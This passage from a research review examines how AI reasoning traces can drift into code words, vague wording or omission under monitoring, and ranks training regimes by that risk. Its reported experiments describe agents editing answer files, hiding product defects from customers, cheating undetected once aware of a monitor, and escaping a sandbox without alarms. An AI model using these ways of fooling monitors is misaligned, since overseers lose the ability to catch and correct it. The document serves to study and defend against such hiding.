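If a term appears in 1 trace in 1,000, an audit of 500 traces has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of including it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 traces, or 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. The number of traces needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p, where p is the fraction of traces containing the term, so a term ten times rarer needs an audit ten times larger.

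An auditor may also read a coded term without recognising it. "I'll water the last two tests" might look like a typing error. An auditor who notices something wrong only one time in ten that the phrase appears would need to read about 30,000 traces for a 95% chance of noticing it. An auditor who never overlooks the phrase, but needs to see it three times before suspecting a pattern, would need to read about 6,300 for the same chance.

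Choosing traces by what the agent did makes the search much easier. Suppose the agent edits the answer file in 2% of runs, and the code appears only in those runs, in 1 of every 20 traces. An auditor who reads 59 traces from those runs has a 95% chance of seeing the code at least once. The auditor can also compare them with traces from runs where the agent did not edit the file. Once somebody suspects a particular word, a program can count it in every trace the developer has kept.

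### Changing the trace to see what the model does

Researchers can test whether a wording carries reasoning by changing the trace and letting the model continue. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a model that answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, a second model rewrote a sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In others, the researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

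The model relied on its reasoning much more for some question sets than for others. When the researchers cut the traces short, they found that the full reasoning had changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the sets, which covered fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. When they inserted mistakes instead, the sets ranked in nearly the same order.

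If inserting a mistake into the trace changes the answer, the model was probably using its written reasoning, though the trace may still have left out something that mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, it may have noticed the error and corrected it, or the inserted sentence may not have been wrong. Lanham and colleagues estimated only that at least 80% of their inserted sentences were plausible mistakes.

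A more direct test for codes is to have a separate model reword the trace, keeping its apparent meaning, and check whether the original model performs as well with the new version. Lanham and colleagues found that it did, so the benefit of the trace did not depend on its exact wording. But their model predated today's reasoning models, and its traces averaged four sentences, so there was little to hide and probably no reason to hide it.

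In the coding agent's case, a rewriter might turn "I'll water the last two tests" into "I'll irrigate the last two tests". If the agent then stops editing the answer file, the word "water" evidently affected its behavior. But the rewriter might instead leave "water" unchanged, and the agent would edit the file as before. A null result therefore rules out only codes that the rewriting would have broken. It also provides no evidence about reasoning that was never in the trace.

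A fall in performance after rewriting doesn't prove that the trace contained a code. The rewriter may have changed "38/40" to "most of the tests" and lost a number the agent needed. To check for this, researchers can run the same rewriter on traces from an early checkpoint. If rewriting lowers the early model's accuracy by two points and the late model's by 30, clumsy rewriting is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

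*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* turns such tests into scores that a developer could calculate throughout training. Its researchers removed the trace, reworded it, or replaced it with one of the same length about an unrelated task. For rewording, the score is

(ln p₂ − ln p₁) / −(ln p₂ + ln p₁),

where p₁ is the probability of the model's answer after its original trace and p₂ is the probability of the same answer after the reworded one. Zero means that rewording made no difference. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 gives −0.91.

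The score exaggerates small losses when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.90 gives a score of −0.83, although the model would still give the same answer nine times in ten. To avoid overinterpreting single values, the researchers compare each model's scores with its scores before the special training.

Researchers tested the scores on copies of a small open model that they had trained to have known faults. One copy learned from traces in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and key terms. Another learned to write reasoning about the wrong task before giving the right answer. A third was given the answer in the question and wrote a justification for it. The scores distinguished these faults from one another. The signs appeared at different points in training, which is a reason to test at many checkpoints. However, the researchers had installed each fault on purpose,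 and a fault that develops gradually in a large model may be mixed with others.

Schulz suggests training a model normally and adding the rewriter only when people start to use the model. If the model performs just as well with the rewriter, that is some evidence that it isn't relying on a code. Using the rewriter during training makes the test less reliable, because the model might learn a code that survives rewriting. If a model develops a code when trained without a rewriter, Schulz suggests training with one rewriter and using a very different one afterwards.

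*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) describes a related safeguard that makes a stronger model write traces a weaker model can use. The same idea could be used to test for drift. If a late checkpoint's traces help outside models less than an early checkpoint's do, but help the model itself just as much, the model's wording has probably become private.

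### Decoding a trace from the model's internal computation

None of these tests reveals what a code means. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tried to recover the meaning from a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes each token. They trained an open model with 70 billion weights to reason in ROT-13, a well-known cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while answering in English. For training data, they used about 85,500 of the model's own responses with the reasoning converted to ROT-13.

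They then asked it 50 questions that required identifying a person and then a state, such as one about the capital of the first female American astronaut's home state. It answered 72% correctly. In its enciphered reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for misspellings.

The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to decode the reasoning. It converts a lower layer's output into a word the same way the model converts its top layer's output, which roughly indicates the word the model is closest to at that stage. When the model wrote a word in cipher, the lens often produced the English word from the later-middle layers, most reliably around layer 58.

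This produced a garbled string of English words for each trace. A small language model rewrote the string as a readable paragraph, and a larger one graded the paragraph's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10. Keeping only the words the lens gave with high confidence worked best. Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as "substantial" and plot the grades, but don't state them in the text.

The method's main attraction is that it didn't use the key to the cipher. But some of its success may have come from the small language model's general knowledge. Given the words "president", "1905", "Roosevelt" and "Albany", the model could fill in most of the argument itself. A reasoning trace about an unfamiliar company's files would be a harder test.

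ROT-13 was also an easy code, because each enciphered word stands for exactly one English word and the model learned it through light training on translations of its own English. Fang and Marks acknowledge that such light training may have left the model's internal computation largely in English. The terms in a code that developed during RL might not correspond to English words. The stand-ins that Skaf and colleagues' model developed for the sides of a coin would make a good next test, because RL produced them and researchers can check what they mean.

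Fang and Marks also tried probes, which detect the pattern of activations associated with one idea. A probe for a person's name responded most strongly where the enciphered text mentioned that person. Probes don't need a word-for-word match, so they might work on stranger codes, but somebody has to decide which ideas to look for.

### Finding euphemisms automatically

Content moderators face a similar problem without access to anyone's internal computation. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that finds euphemisms from the sentences around them. The program blanks out a known term, such as the name of a drug, in posts that contain it and uses a language model to predict which words could fill the gap. Almost any word fits a sentence like "Why is it so hard to find ___?", so the program keeps a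 sentence only if a known term is among the model's top five predictions. It then ranks candidate words by their total probability across the remaining sentences.

A second program predicts what each euphemism means. It is trained on sentences with known terms blanked out. It is then given sentences with the euphemism blanked out and selects the known term that the euphemism most likely replaced.

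| Subject | Posts | Euphemisms among top 10 candidates | Among top 100 | Correct meaning on first guess | Correct by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1.27 million | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
| Weapons | 0.31 million | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sex | 2.89 million | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

These results were much better than chance and better than earlier programs', but a moderator would still have to check every candidate. They also slightly understate the first program's accuracy. The researchers checked ten of its supposed errors about drugs and judged that only five were wrong. The other five had been counted as errors because the reference list was incomplete. The researchers could not measure how many euphemisms the program missed.

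They also did not test the method against people trying to evade it. Many of the words in their data may have been those communities' ordinary terms. They expected the method to be somewhat resistant to evasion, because a writer who disguises the whole sentence as well as the word may confuse the intended readers. That risk is smaller for a model writing for itself.

In other respects, reasoning traces suit the method better than social media posts do. A developer can take plain sentences from an early checkpoint, such as "I can change the stored answers", and see which words later appear in the same position. Records of the agent's actions can then show whether the new word accompanies the same act. The method would fail on shorthand, which leaves too few surrounding words to work from.

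In these results, finding a euphemism was generally easier than working out what it meant. Newer language models showed the same gap in Fillies and colleagues' experiment. Finding the euphemism is sometimes enough, because a monitor that can't interpret "water" could still pass the run to an engineer, who can look at the file.

### Better behaviour or better hiding

Suppose a coding agent cheats in 20% of runs and a trace monitor catches 90% of the cheating. Ignoring false alarms, the monitor flags 18% of runs. After more training, it flags only 2%. The agent may now cheat in only about 2.2% of runs while the monitor works as well as before, or it may still cheat in 20% of runs while the monitor catches only 10% of the cheating. The flag rate is the cheating rate multiplied by the monitor's catch rate, so you can't tell from it which one fell. Similarly, after Instagram's ban, anyone counting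 only the banned hashtags would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

To tell the two apart, the developer needs a count of cheating that doesn't depend on the trace. It could choose 400 runs at random, whether or not the monitor flagged them, compare the answer file before and after each run, and try the agent's code on tests the agent has never seen. Finding cheating in about nine runs would suggest that the agent cheats less, while finding it in about 80 would suggest that it hides its cheating better. The developer can then work out what share of the confirmed cheats the monitor had flagged. Both changes may have happened at once, as they did with Baker and colleagues' agent.

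If a sample of 500 unflagged runs contains no cheating, the true rate among unflagged runs could still be as high as 0.6%, by the same calculation as in the audit. At that rate, a million unflagged runs would include 6,000 with cheating.

The number of flags can also fall because the agent has fewer chances to cheat. If the developer repaired the faulty tests, for example, the agent may be as willing to cheat as before. The developer can test for this with planted opportunities, which are tasks with a known loophole that it gives to every checkpoint but never trains on. The number of cheats at each checkpoint then shows whether the agent still exploits the loopholes, and the monitor's flags show whether it still writes about doing so.

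Planted transcripts are a poor substitute for an agent's real ones. To run this kind of test, a developer writes or generates examples of misbehaviour and checks whether the monitor spots them. If the examples use plain wording but the agent now uses a code word such as "water", the monitor could catch 90% of the examples but only 10% of the agent's real cheats. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how researchers had generated them.

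Planted opportunities to cheat can also fail, because the agent may recognise them. 凤凰网科技 reports that UK AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If an agent never cheats on the planted tasks but random checks keep finding altered files in its ordinary work, the planted tasks are probably too obvious.

Checking a model's actions only works when the actions show evidence of misbehavior. An altered file does, but a biased recommendation may look like an honest mistake. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. Action monitors also miss misbehavior that leaves more evidence. In UK AISI's least protected sandbox, the newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, escaped without setting off an alarm in 32% of the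 attempts it carried out.

### From open codes to silence

A trace's readability is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the least readable traces are often the easiest to notice.

| Form | How easy to notice | How easy to read once noticed | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cipher or extreme shorthand | Very easy | Hard without a key | Rewording, decoding from activations |
| Substituted word | Fairly easy if it looks out of place | Often possible from context | Word counts, fill-in-the-blank tests |
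| Vague wording | Hard, because honest agents write the same way | Only by matching it with actions | Comparing traces for different actions |
| Reasoning hidden in text about something else | Very hard | Very hard | Rewording |
| Omission | Nothing to notice | Nothing to read | Actions, activations, follow-up questions |

An overseer can notice an open cipher without being able to read it, and can then refuse to let the agent act. A developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint. A penalty on whatever the monitor notices would therefore tend to remove open ciphers and leave the forms lower in the table. Schulz and colleagues found that hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text is harder for models to learn than open codes, which is somewhat reassuring, but a model can also leave reasoning out of the trace without using any code.

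Even so, an overseer can sometimes detect an omission by comparing many runs with and without a hint, as Guan and colleagues did in their intervention evaluations. The overseer can also test the model without a trace. If the model does a task just as well without one, a harmless-looking trace on that task is weak evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

Overseers can also ask a model follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they were given the reasoning the model wrote in reply. They also found that a weak monitor improved when it spent longer on each case, and improved faster if it could read the trace. A model that has learned not to mention cheating might not mention it in its replies either, so overseers need to check the replies against the model's actions.

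Activations may hold information that the model never writes down. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained one program to compress a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another to answer questions about the model from that list. Together, the programs could detect when a model had received a secret hint. But an overseer has to think to ask about a hint, whereas an odd word in a trace can raise suspicion in someone who didn't know what to look for.

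## Which monitoring regimes provoke drift

A monitor's flag can affect a model's later wording only if it feeds back to the model in some way. The flag might lower a reward, which changes the model's weights. It might stop a task, which the model can notice, or lead the developer to retrain the model or release a different one. Two developers can therefore run the same monitor over the same traces and end up with models that write differently.

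### Reading traces without acting on them

If engineers read the coding agent's traces but don't act on them, the flags can't affect the agent. Two experiments included a similar condition. Baker and colleagues' agent kept writing its plans to cheat in its traces when only the test results affected its reward. The model in Google's experiment also kept mentioning its cheating once Google hid the traces from the scoring. Both runs were too small to rule out slow drift from other causes.

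The closest human case is Twitter, which did not restrict eating-disorder hashtags, and there was no significant change in how people spelled them. Chancellor proposed that Instagram keep such hashtags searchable and add links to sources of help, which would have come close to this regime.

Monitoring that never leads to action is probably rare, because few developers would read "I can change the stored answers" in a trace and do nothing. Later models may also learn from published papers that people read reasoning traces.

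### Blocking actions in deployment

Blocking a released agent's action doesn't change the agent's weights, but the failed edit or stopped task becomes part of its context. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, it can use that information in later ones.

*Noticing the Watcher* describes an experiment on how much models can infer from being blocked. The models worked through a series of episodes, each with a main task and a secret side task, and the researchers told them that their reasoning was private. A hidden monitor read the reasoning anyway and blocked an episode when it looked suspicious. Leading models could work out from the blocks alone that a monitor existed. That is a step towards evasion, but a model would still need the ability to get past the monitor, and an agent with no secret task has less reason to try.

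TikTok users who posted videos were in much the same position when they used removal notices to guess how the filter worked. Weibo sometimes avoided giving such clues by hiding a post from everyone except its writer. A developer can't easily copy this, because an agent will notice that a file hasn't changed. But the developer can choose what triggers the block. If the agent needs permission to change the answer file, trying to change it triggers the block whatever the agent wrote in its trace, so the agent has little reason to connect the block with its wording.

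### Penalising words or a monitor's verdict

When a penalty depends on a list of words, the easiest way to avoid it is to use a word that isn't on the list. Skaf and colleagues' models found substitutes for the penalized words, as Instagram users had done with banned hashtags.

Synonyms are less useful against an AI monitor that understands what it reads, so the model has to say less or change its behavior. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, it did some of both. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduced the hiding on open models, so the evidence no longer comes only from one company's private systems. Weibo's human censors are the nearest comparison, though nobody knows how many people they silenced.

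A developer might still adopt such a penalty because of outside demands. Skaf and colleagues point out that customers or regulators may prefer traces that show no apparent harmful intent. The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend that companies publish their models' raw traces, since publication would give companies a reason to clean up the traces.

Bakker and Anwar cite earlier research that reversed the reward, so that the model was rewarded when the monitor judged it correctly, and found only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong score gives a model little information about how to change its trace.

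### Penalising outputs only

After Baker and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI proposed training only against monitors that see a model's outputs but not its trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that traces can still learn to hide bad behaviour under such training, and identified two ways this happens.

One is spillover, in which a model trained to produce safe-looking outputs makes its traces look safe too.

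The other comes from the order of the text. The trace precedes the output and influences it, so training can reinforce a safe-looking trace for leading to a safe-looking output. Suppose the coding agent always earns 1 point by editing the stored answers, and loses that point if its final report mentions tampering. If the report mentions tampering after 80% of the traces that state the plan, and after 10% of those that don't, the average rewards are

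- trace states the plan: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- trace leaves it out: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Nobody has scored the trace, yet leaving the plan out is worth 0.7 points.

A developer could remove this incentive by using the penalty to adjust only the words of the report. The words of the trace would then depend only on the test results, which earn 1 point either way. Spillover would remain, because adjusting the report still changes weights that the trace depends on. To prevent that, the developer could have one model write the trace and another write the report, and apply the penalty only to the second.

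The paper introduces two mitigations for these two problems. Compared with regular training, they achieved a Pareto improvement, meaning that monitorability, task performance or both improved and neither got worse. That is encouraging, because developers might not protect traces if doing so reduced performance. Bakker and Anwar's own method uses a similar separation, with one part of the training signal adjusting only the trace and another adjusting only the output.

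In the 2026 experiments with leaked score sheets and other loopholes, penalising only the final summaries also led models to hide their cheating, which supports the main finding. The human studies offer no good comparison because none of the researchers looked at private writing.

Although the experiments on this regime are modest, it matters because every developer trains on outputs. Redwood Research thinks spillover could plausibly have affected OpenAI's traces more than the small share of training in which a grader accidentally saw them. Claude models seem to write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. Redwood suspects that Claude models don't distinguish strongly between the space for thinking and the space for answering, and sometimes think in the answer. If so, training on answers would also shape their reasoning. This is a guess from outside Anthropic, and Redwood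 also considers it plausible that early training examples taught the models to leave reasoning out.

Even a penalty meant to keep a model's wording stable might provoke drift. Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI told models about flaws in a programming environment and asked them not to exploit the flaws, but the models learned to do so during RL. In one run, the researchers added a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for departing from its initial behavior. That model cheated with traces that did not match its actions, while a model trained without the penalty cheated openly.

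The way the penalty is calculated may explain this difference. If the starting model would write "I'll use the flaw" once in 10,000 times, a model that now writes it every time incurs a penalty proportional to ln 10,000 (about 9.2). A model that cheats without saying so avoids that part of the penalty. But the difference was between two runs and could have other causes.

### Telling the model that it is monitored

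In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether training a model on descriptions of a monitor was enough to change its reasoning traces. They first used documents to train models to hide known product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on more documents about this behaviour. They trained a second copy on documents about a monitor that looked for signs of the deception in reasoning traces, with detection leading to shutdown. Both copies received the same number of documents, and none of the documents contained an example trace.

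The table shows how the two copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, responded across all the test scenarios, roughly half of which involved a defect.

| Copy of gpt-oss-120b | Deceived and caught | Deceived and not caught | All deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only about the behaviour | 44.7% | 1.7% | 46.4% |
| Also read about the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 37.7% |

Reading about the monitor made the model somewhat less deceptive, but much better at avoiding detection. The monitor caught 32% of deceptive responses, down from 96%. In scenarios with a defect, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9%. It also rose in the other seven models.

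The monitor-aware copy's traces mostly discussed, in general terms, what to tell the customer. A second AI model judged that 93.8% of the first copy's traces could only have come from a scenario with a defect, compared with 38.4% of the monitor-aware copy's. When the researchers turned written reasoning off, the monitor-aware copy deceived in only 16.6% of responses. This suggests that the vague traces still helped it deceive, although turning off the trace may change a model's behaviour in other ways too.

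The effect was weaker when the model had to write down more of its reasoning. In a harder task, models had to construct a complete command to steal login credentials. Detection by the monitor fell by 7.4% on turns when gpt-oss-120b carried out the theft, and by 22.5% on turns when it did not need to mention the theft. Across the eight models, those with more control over their traces hid their deception better (correlation 0.80), but the sample is small and several of the models belonged to the same families.

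Haskins and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b with RL on programming problems that had a loophole, with a penalty when a trace monitor detected reasoning about rewriting the tests. Averaged over five runs of each kind, copies that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than control copies, although both started at similar rates. Knowing about a monitor can therefore make a penalty more harmful.

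A reader of the study proposed a less sinister explanation. The model already had instructions not to confirm internal information to outsiders, so it may have applied the same rule to a trace it believed outsiders could read. The researchers accept that simple avoidance of the topic might explain some of the result. They also note that their monitor was simpler than the best in use, and that their documents gave the models far more concentrated exposure to the subject than ordinary training text does. They say the result shows that this can happen, but do not conclude that it is likely in today's models.

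The closest human case is a TikTok creator who avoids a harmless word because of a rumour about the filter. GPT-6 Astra's shortened traces show that the effect can occur in a leading model without special documents.

### Rewarding informative traces

The penalties discussed so far all encourage a model to leave information out of its trace. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model when its trace carried information about its output. This reward prevented hiding during RL, even when they were also training against a monitor. It also reduced reward hacking on tasks with faulty rewards.

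Bakker and Anwar later made this mutual-information reward a separate stage of training. The model makes several attempts at each task. The program then calculates how probable each output is after its own trace, and how probable it would have been after the traces of the other attempts. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward is

ln(probability after its own trace) − ln(average probability after all the traces).

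Suppose the coding agent repairs the function in one attempt and edits the answers in another, and writes in each trace which it will do. If the repair has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the agent writes "two left, finishing now" in both traces, the repair is equally likely after either and the reward is zero.

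The full method has two refinements. The reward stops rising once a trace is among the most informative quarter, so training concentrates on the least informative traces. A second term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from giving existing wording a new private meaning.

The table shows what the full method restored in their three damaged models.

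| Cause of damage | Measure | Damaged model | After the new stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for long traces | Average legibility and coverage, out of 4 (originally 3.79) | 3.48 | about 3.66 |
| Training against a monitor | Runs with cheating | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| | Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about monitoring | Denials of a known defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

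In the second model, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of runs to about 17%, and the monitor's false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. In the third, a reproduction of Haskins and colleagues' model, undetected denials fell from about 34% of the runs with a defect to less than 2%. The compressed model recovered a little over half of what it had lost on science questions while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only about a quarter.

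Longer traces don't explain most of this. When the researchers simply rewarded the second model for writing more, until its traces were about as long as with the new method, the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. But for the compressed model, rewarding length worked about as well as the new method.

Much of the improvement in the second model came from better behaviour. When Bakker and Anwar gave the repaired model's traces to the damaged model, the damaged model mostly turned them into correct programs. The new stage had evidently led the model to plan honest solutions, which it could already carry out.

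Rewarding informativeness still puts pressure on the trace, since it makes some wordings more likely to persist than others. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid, where appropriate, training traces for anything except better outputs and actions, and this reward goes against that advice. But the Forum allows for exceptions, and the usual objection to such training is weaker here because a model can't earn the reward with an uninformative trace and has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

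The weakness is that the model itself reads the traces. If the agent always wrote "water" before editing the answers and "soil" before repairing the function, its traces would be as informative to it as plain English. The penalty for new meanings discourages the model from inventing such a code, but it wouldn't remove one the model already had. The experiments did not test this, because the damaged models had mainly stopped writing things down. A trace can also predict an action without revealing the reason for it.

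Bakker and Anwar say that the method cannot guarantee that a model has no hidden reasoning, and that researchers still need to test whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion. They found no meaningful increase in the compressed model's control over its traces after they adjusted for length. The human studies offer no parallel, because none of the platforms they covered rewarded people for speaking plainly.

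### Choosing which models to keep

A developer that never uses monitor results as a training reward can still select for models that hide their cheating. Suppose it trains ten candidate models. Five don't cheat, three cheat and mention it in their reasoning traces, and two cheat without mentioning it. Discarding the three that the monitor flags lowers the share of cheating models from five in ten to two in seven, which is an improvement, but both of the remaining cheating models do it silently. If the developer trains the next generation on the remaining models' outputs, the new models may learn to cheat silently too.

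This kind of selection is weak compared with RL. A choice among ten models can carry at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information from the monitor, while an RL run that scores a million traces as flagged or unflagged can carry up to a million bits. Discarding a model also doesn't change the ones that remain.

Retraining is riskier. If a developer keeps changing the training tasks and rerunning the monitor until the flags stop, it is searching by hand for a model that the monitor passes. Redwood Research warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might push models towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected. A developer could protect itself by keeping one monitor out of these decisions and using it only for a final check. That works only until the developer starts making changes in response to the final check too.

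No published experiment has measured this effect in reasoning models, and Baker and colleagues saw no sign of it after they fixed the flawed tasks that their monitor had found. The closest human case is Weibo's closure of accounts. The accounts that stayed open may have been harmless, or their owners may have been more careful.

### What developers say they do

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they try to keep trace monitors out of training, but they rely on traces to different degrees. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's risk report depends little on monitorability, so Redwood does not regard Anthropic's mistakes with traces as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

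OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors the agents it uses internally. Probes check a model's activations, then an AI reviewer examines the model's actions. An agent then investigates, followed by a further automated investigation, before people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. A separate part of the design deals with the risk of giving agents an incentive to hide.

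Traces have entered the reward calculation even when developers intended to keep them out. The error that exposed traces to the reward calculation in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of its training. For the earlier Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have decided clearly whether it wanted to avoid training on traces.

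Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward calculation received would probably have caught the largest of these errors. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%.

The chance is about 1% for an error that affects 1 episode in 10,000. Redwood suggests changing only the trace and seeing whether the reward changes, a check that a program can run on far more episodes. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

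OpenAI built an automated system to detect training on reasoning traces, ran it over past training runs, and found that it had accidentally trained on traces. Having the system makes further accidents less likely. But such a system checks whether the grader's input contains traces, so it would not detect spillover into traces from penalties on outputs.

### A ranking by risk

The table ranks the regimes by how likely each is, in its usual form, to leave a capable AI monitor with less usable evidence.

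| Rank | Regime | Most likely change | Basis for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalising an AI monitor's verdict on the trace | Omission and vague wording | Experiment |
| 2 | Penalising outputs only | Omission of whatever outputs must not mention | Experiment, but the effect on leading models is unknown |
| 3 | Penalising listed words | Substitutes | Experiment and a close human parallel |
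| 4 | Telling the model that it is monitored | Vague wording or shorter traces | Experiment, mostly with unusually heavy exposure |
| 5 | Discarding or retraining flagged models | Omission, passed on to later models | Argument and analogy |
| 6 | Blocking actions in deployment | More guarded wording within a task | Experiment on noticing the monitor, analogy for the wording |
| 7 | Rewarding informative traces | Clearer statements of what the model will do | Experiment for the benefit, argument for the remaining risk |
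| 8 | Reading without acting | None from the monitor | Experiment |

Several of these rankings depend on the circumstances. Word lists would rank first for an overseer who relies on a word filter, because substitute words would defeat the filter completely. Rewarding informative traces improved monitoring in the experiments, but it ranks above merely reading them because a developer might come to trust traces that a different monitor could not use.

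The middle ranks are the least certain. Telling a model about its monitor could rank higher as models gain control over their traces, since the models with the most control hid best in Haskins and colleagues' experiments. Blocking would move close to the top if a developer later trained on the blocked sessions as examples of failure, because each block would then penalize the trace that triggered it.
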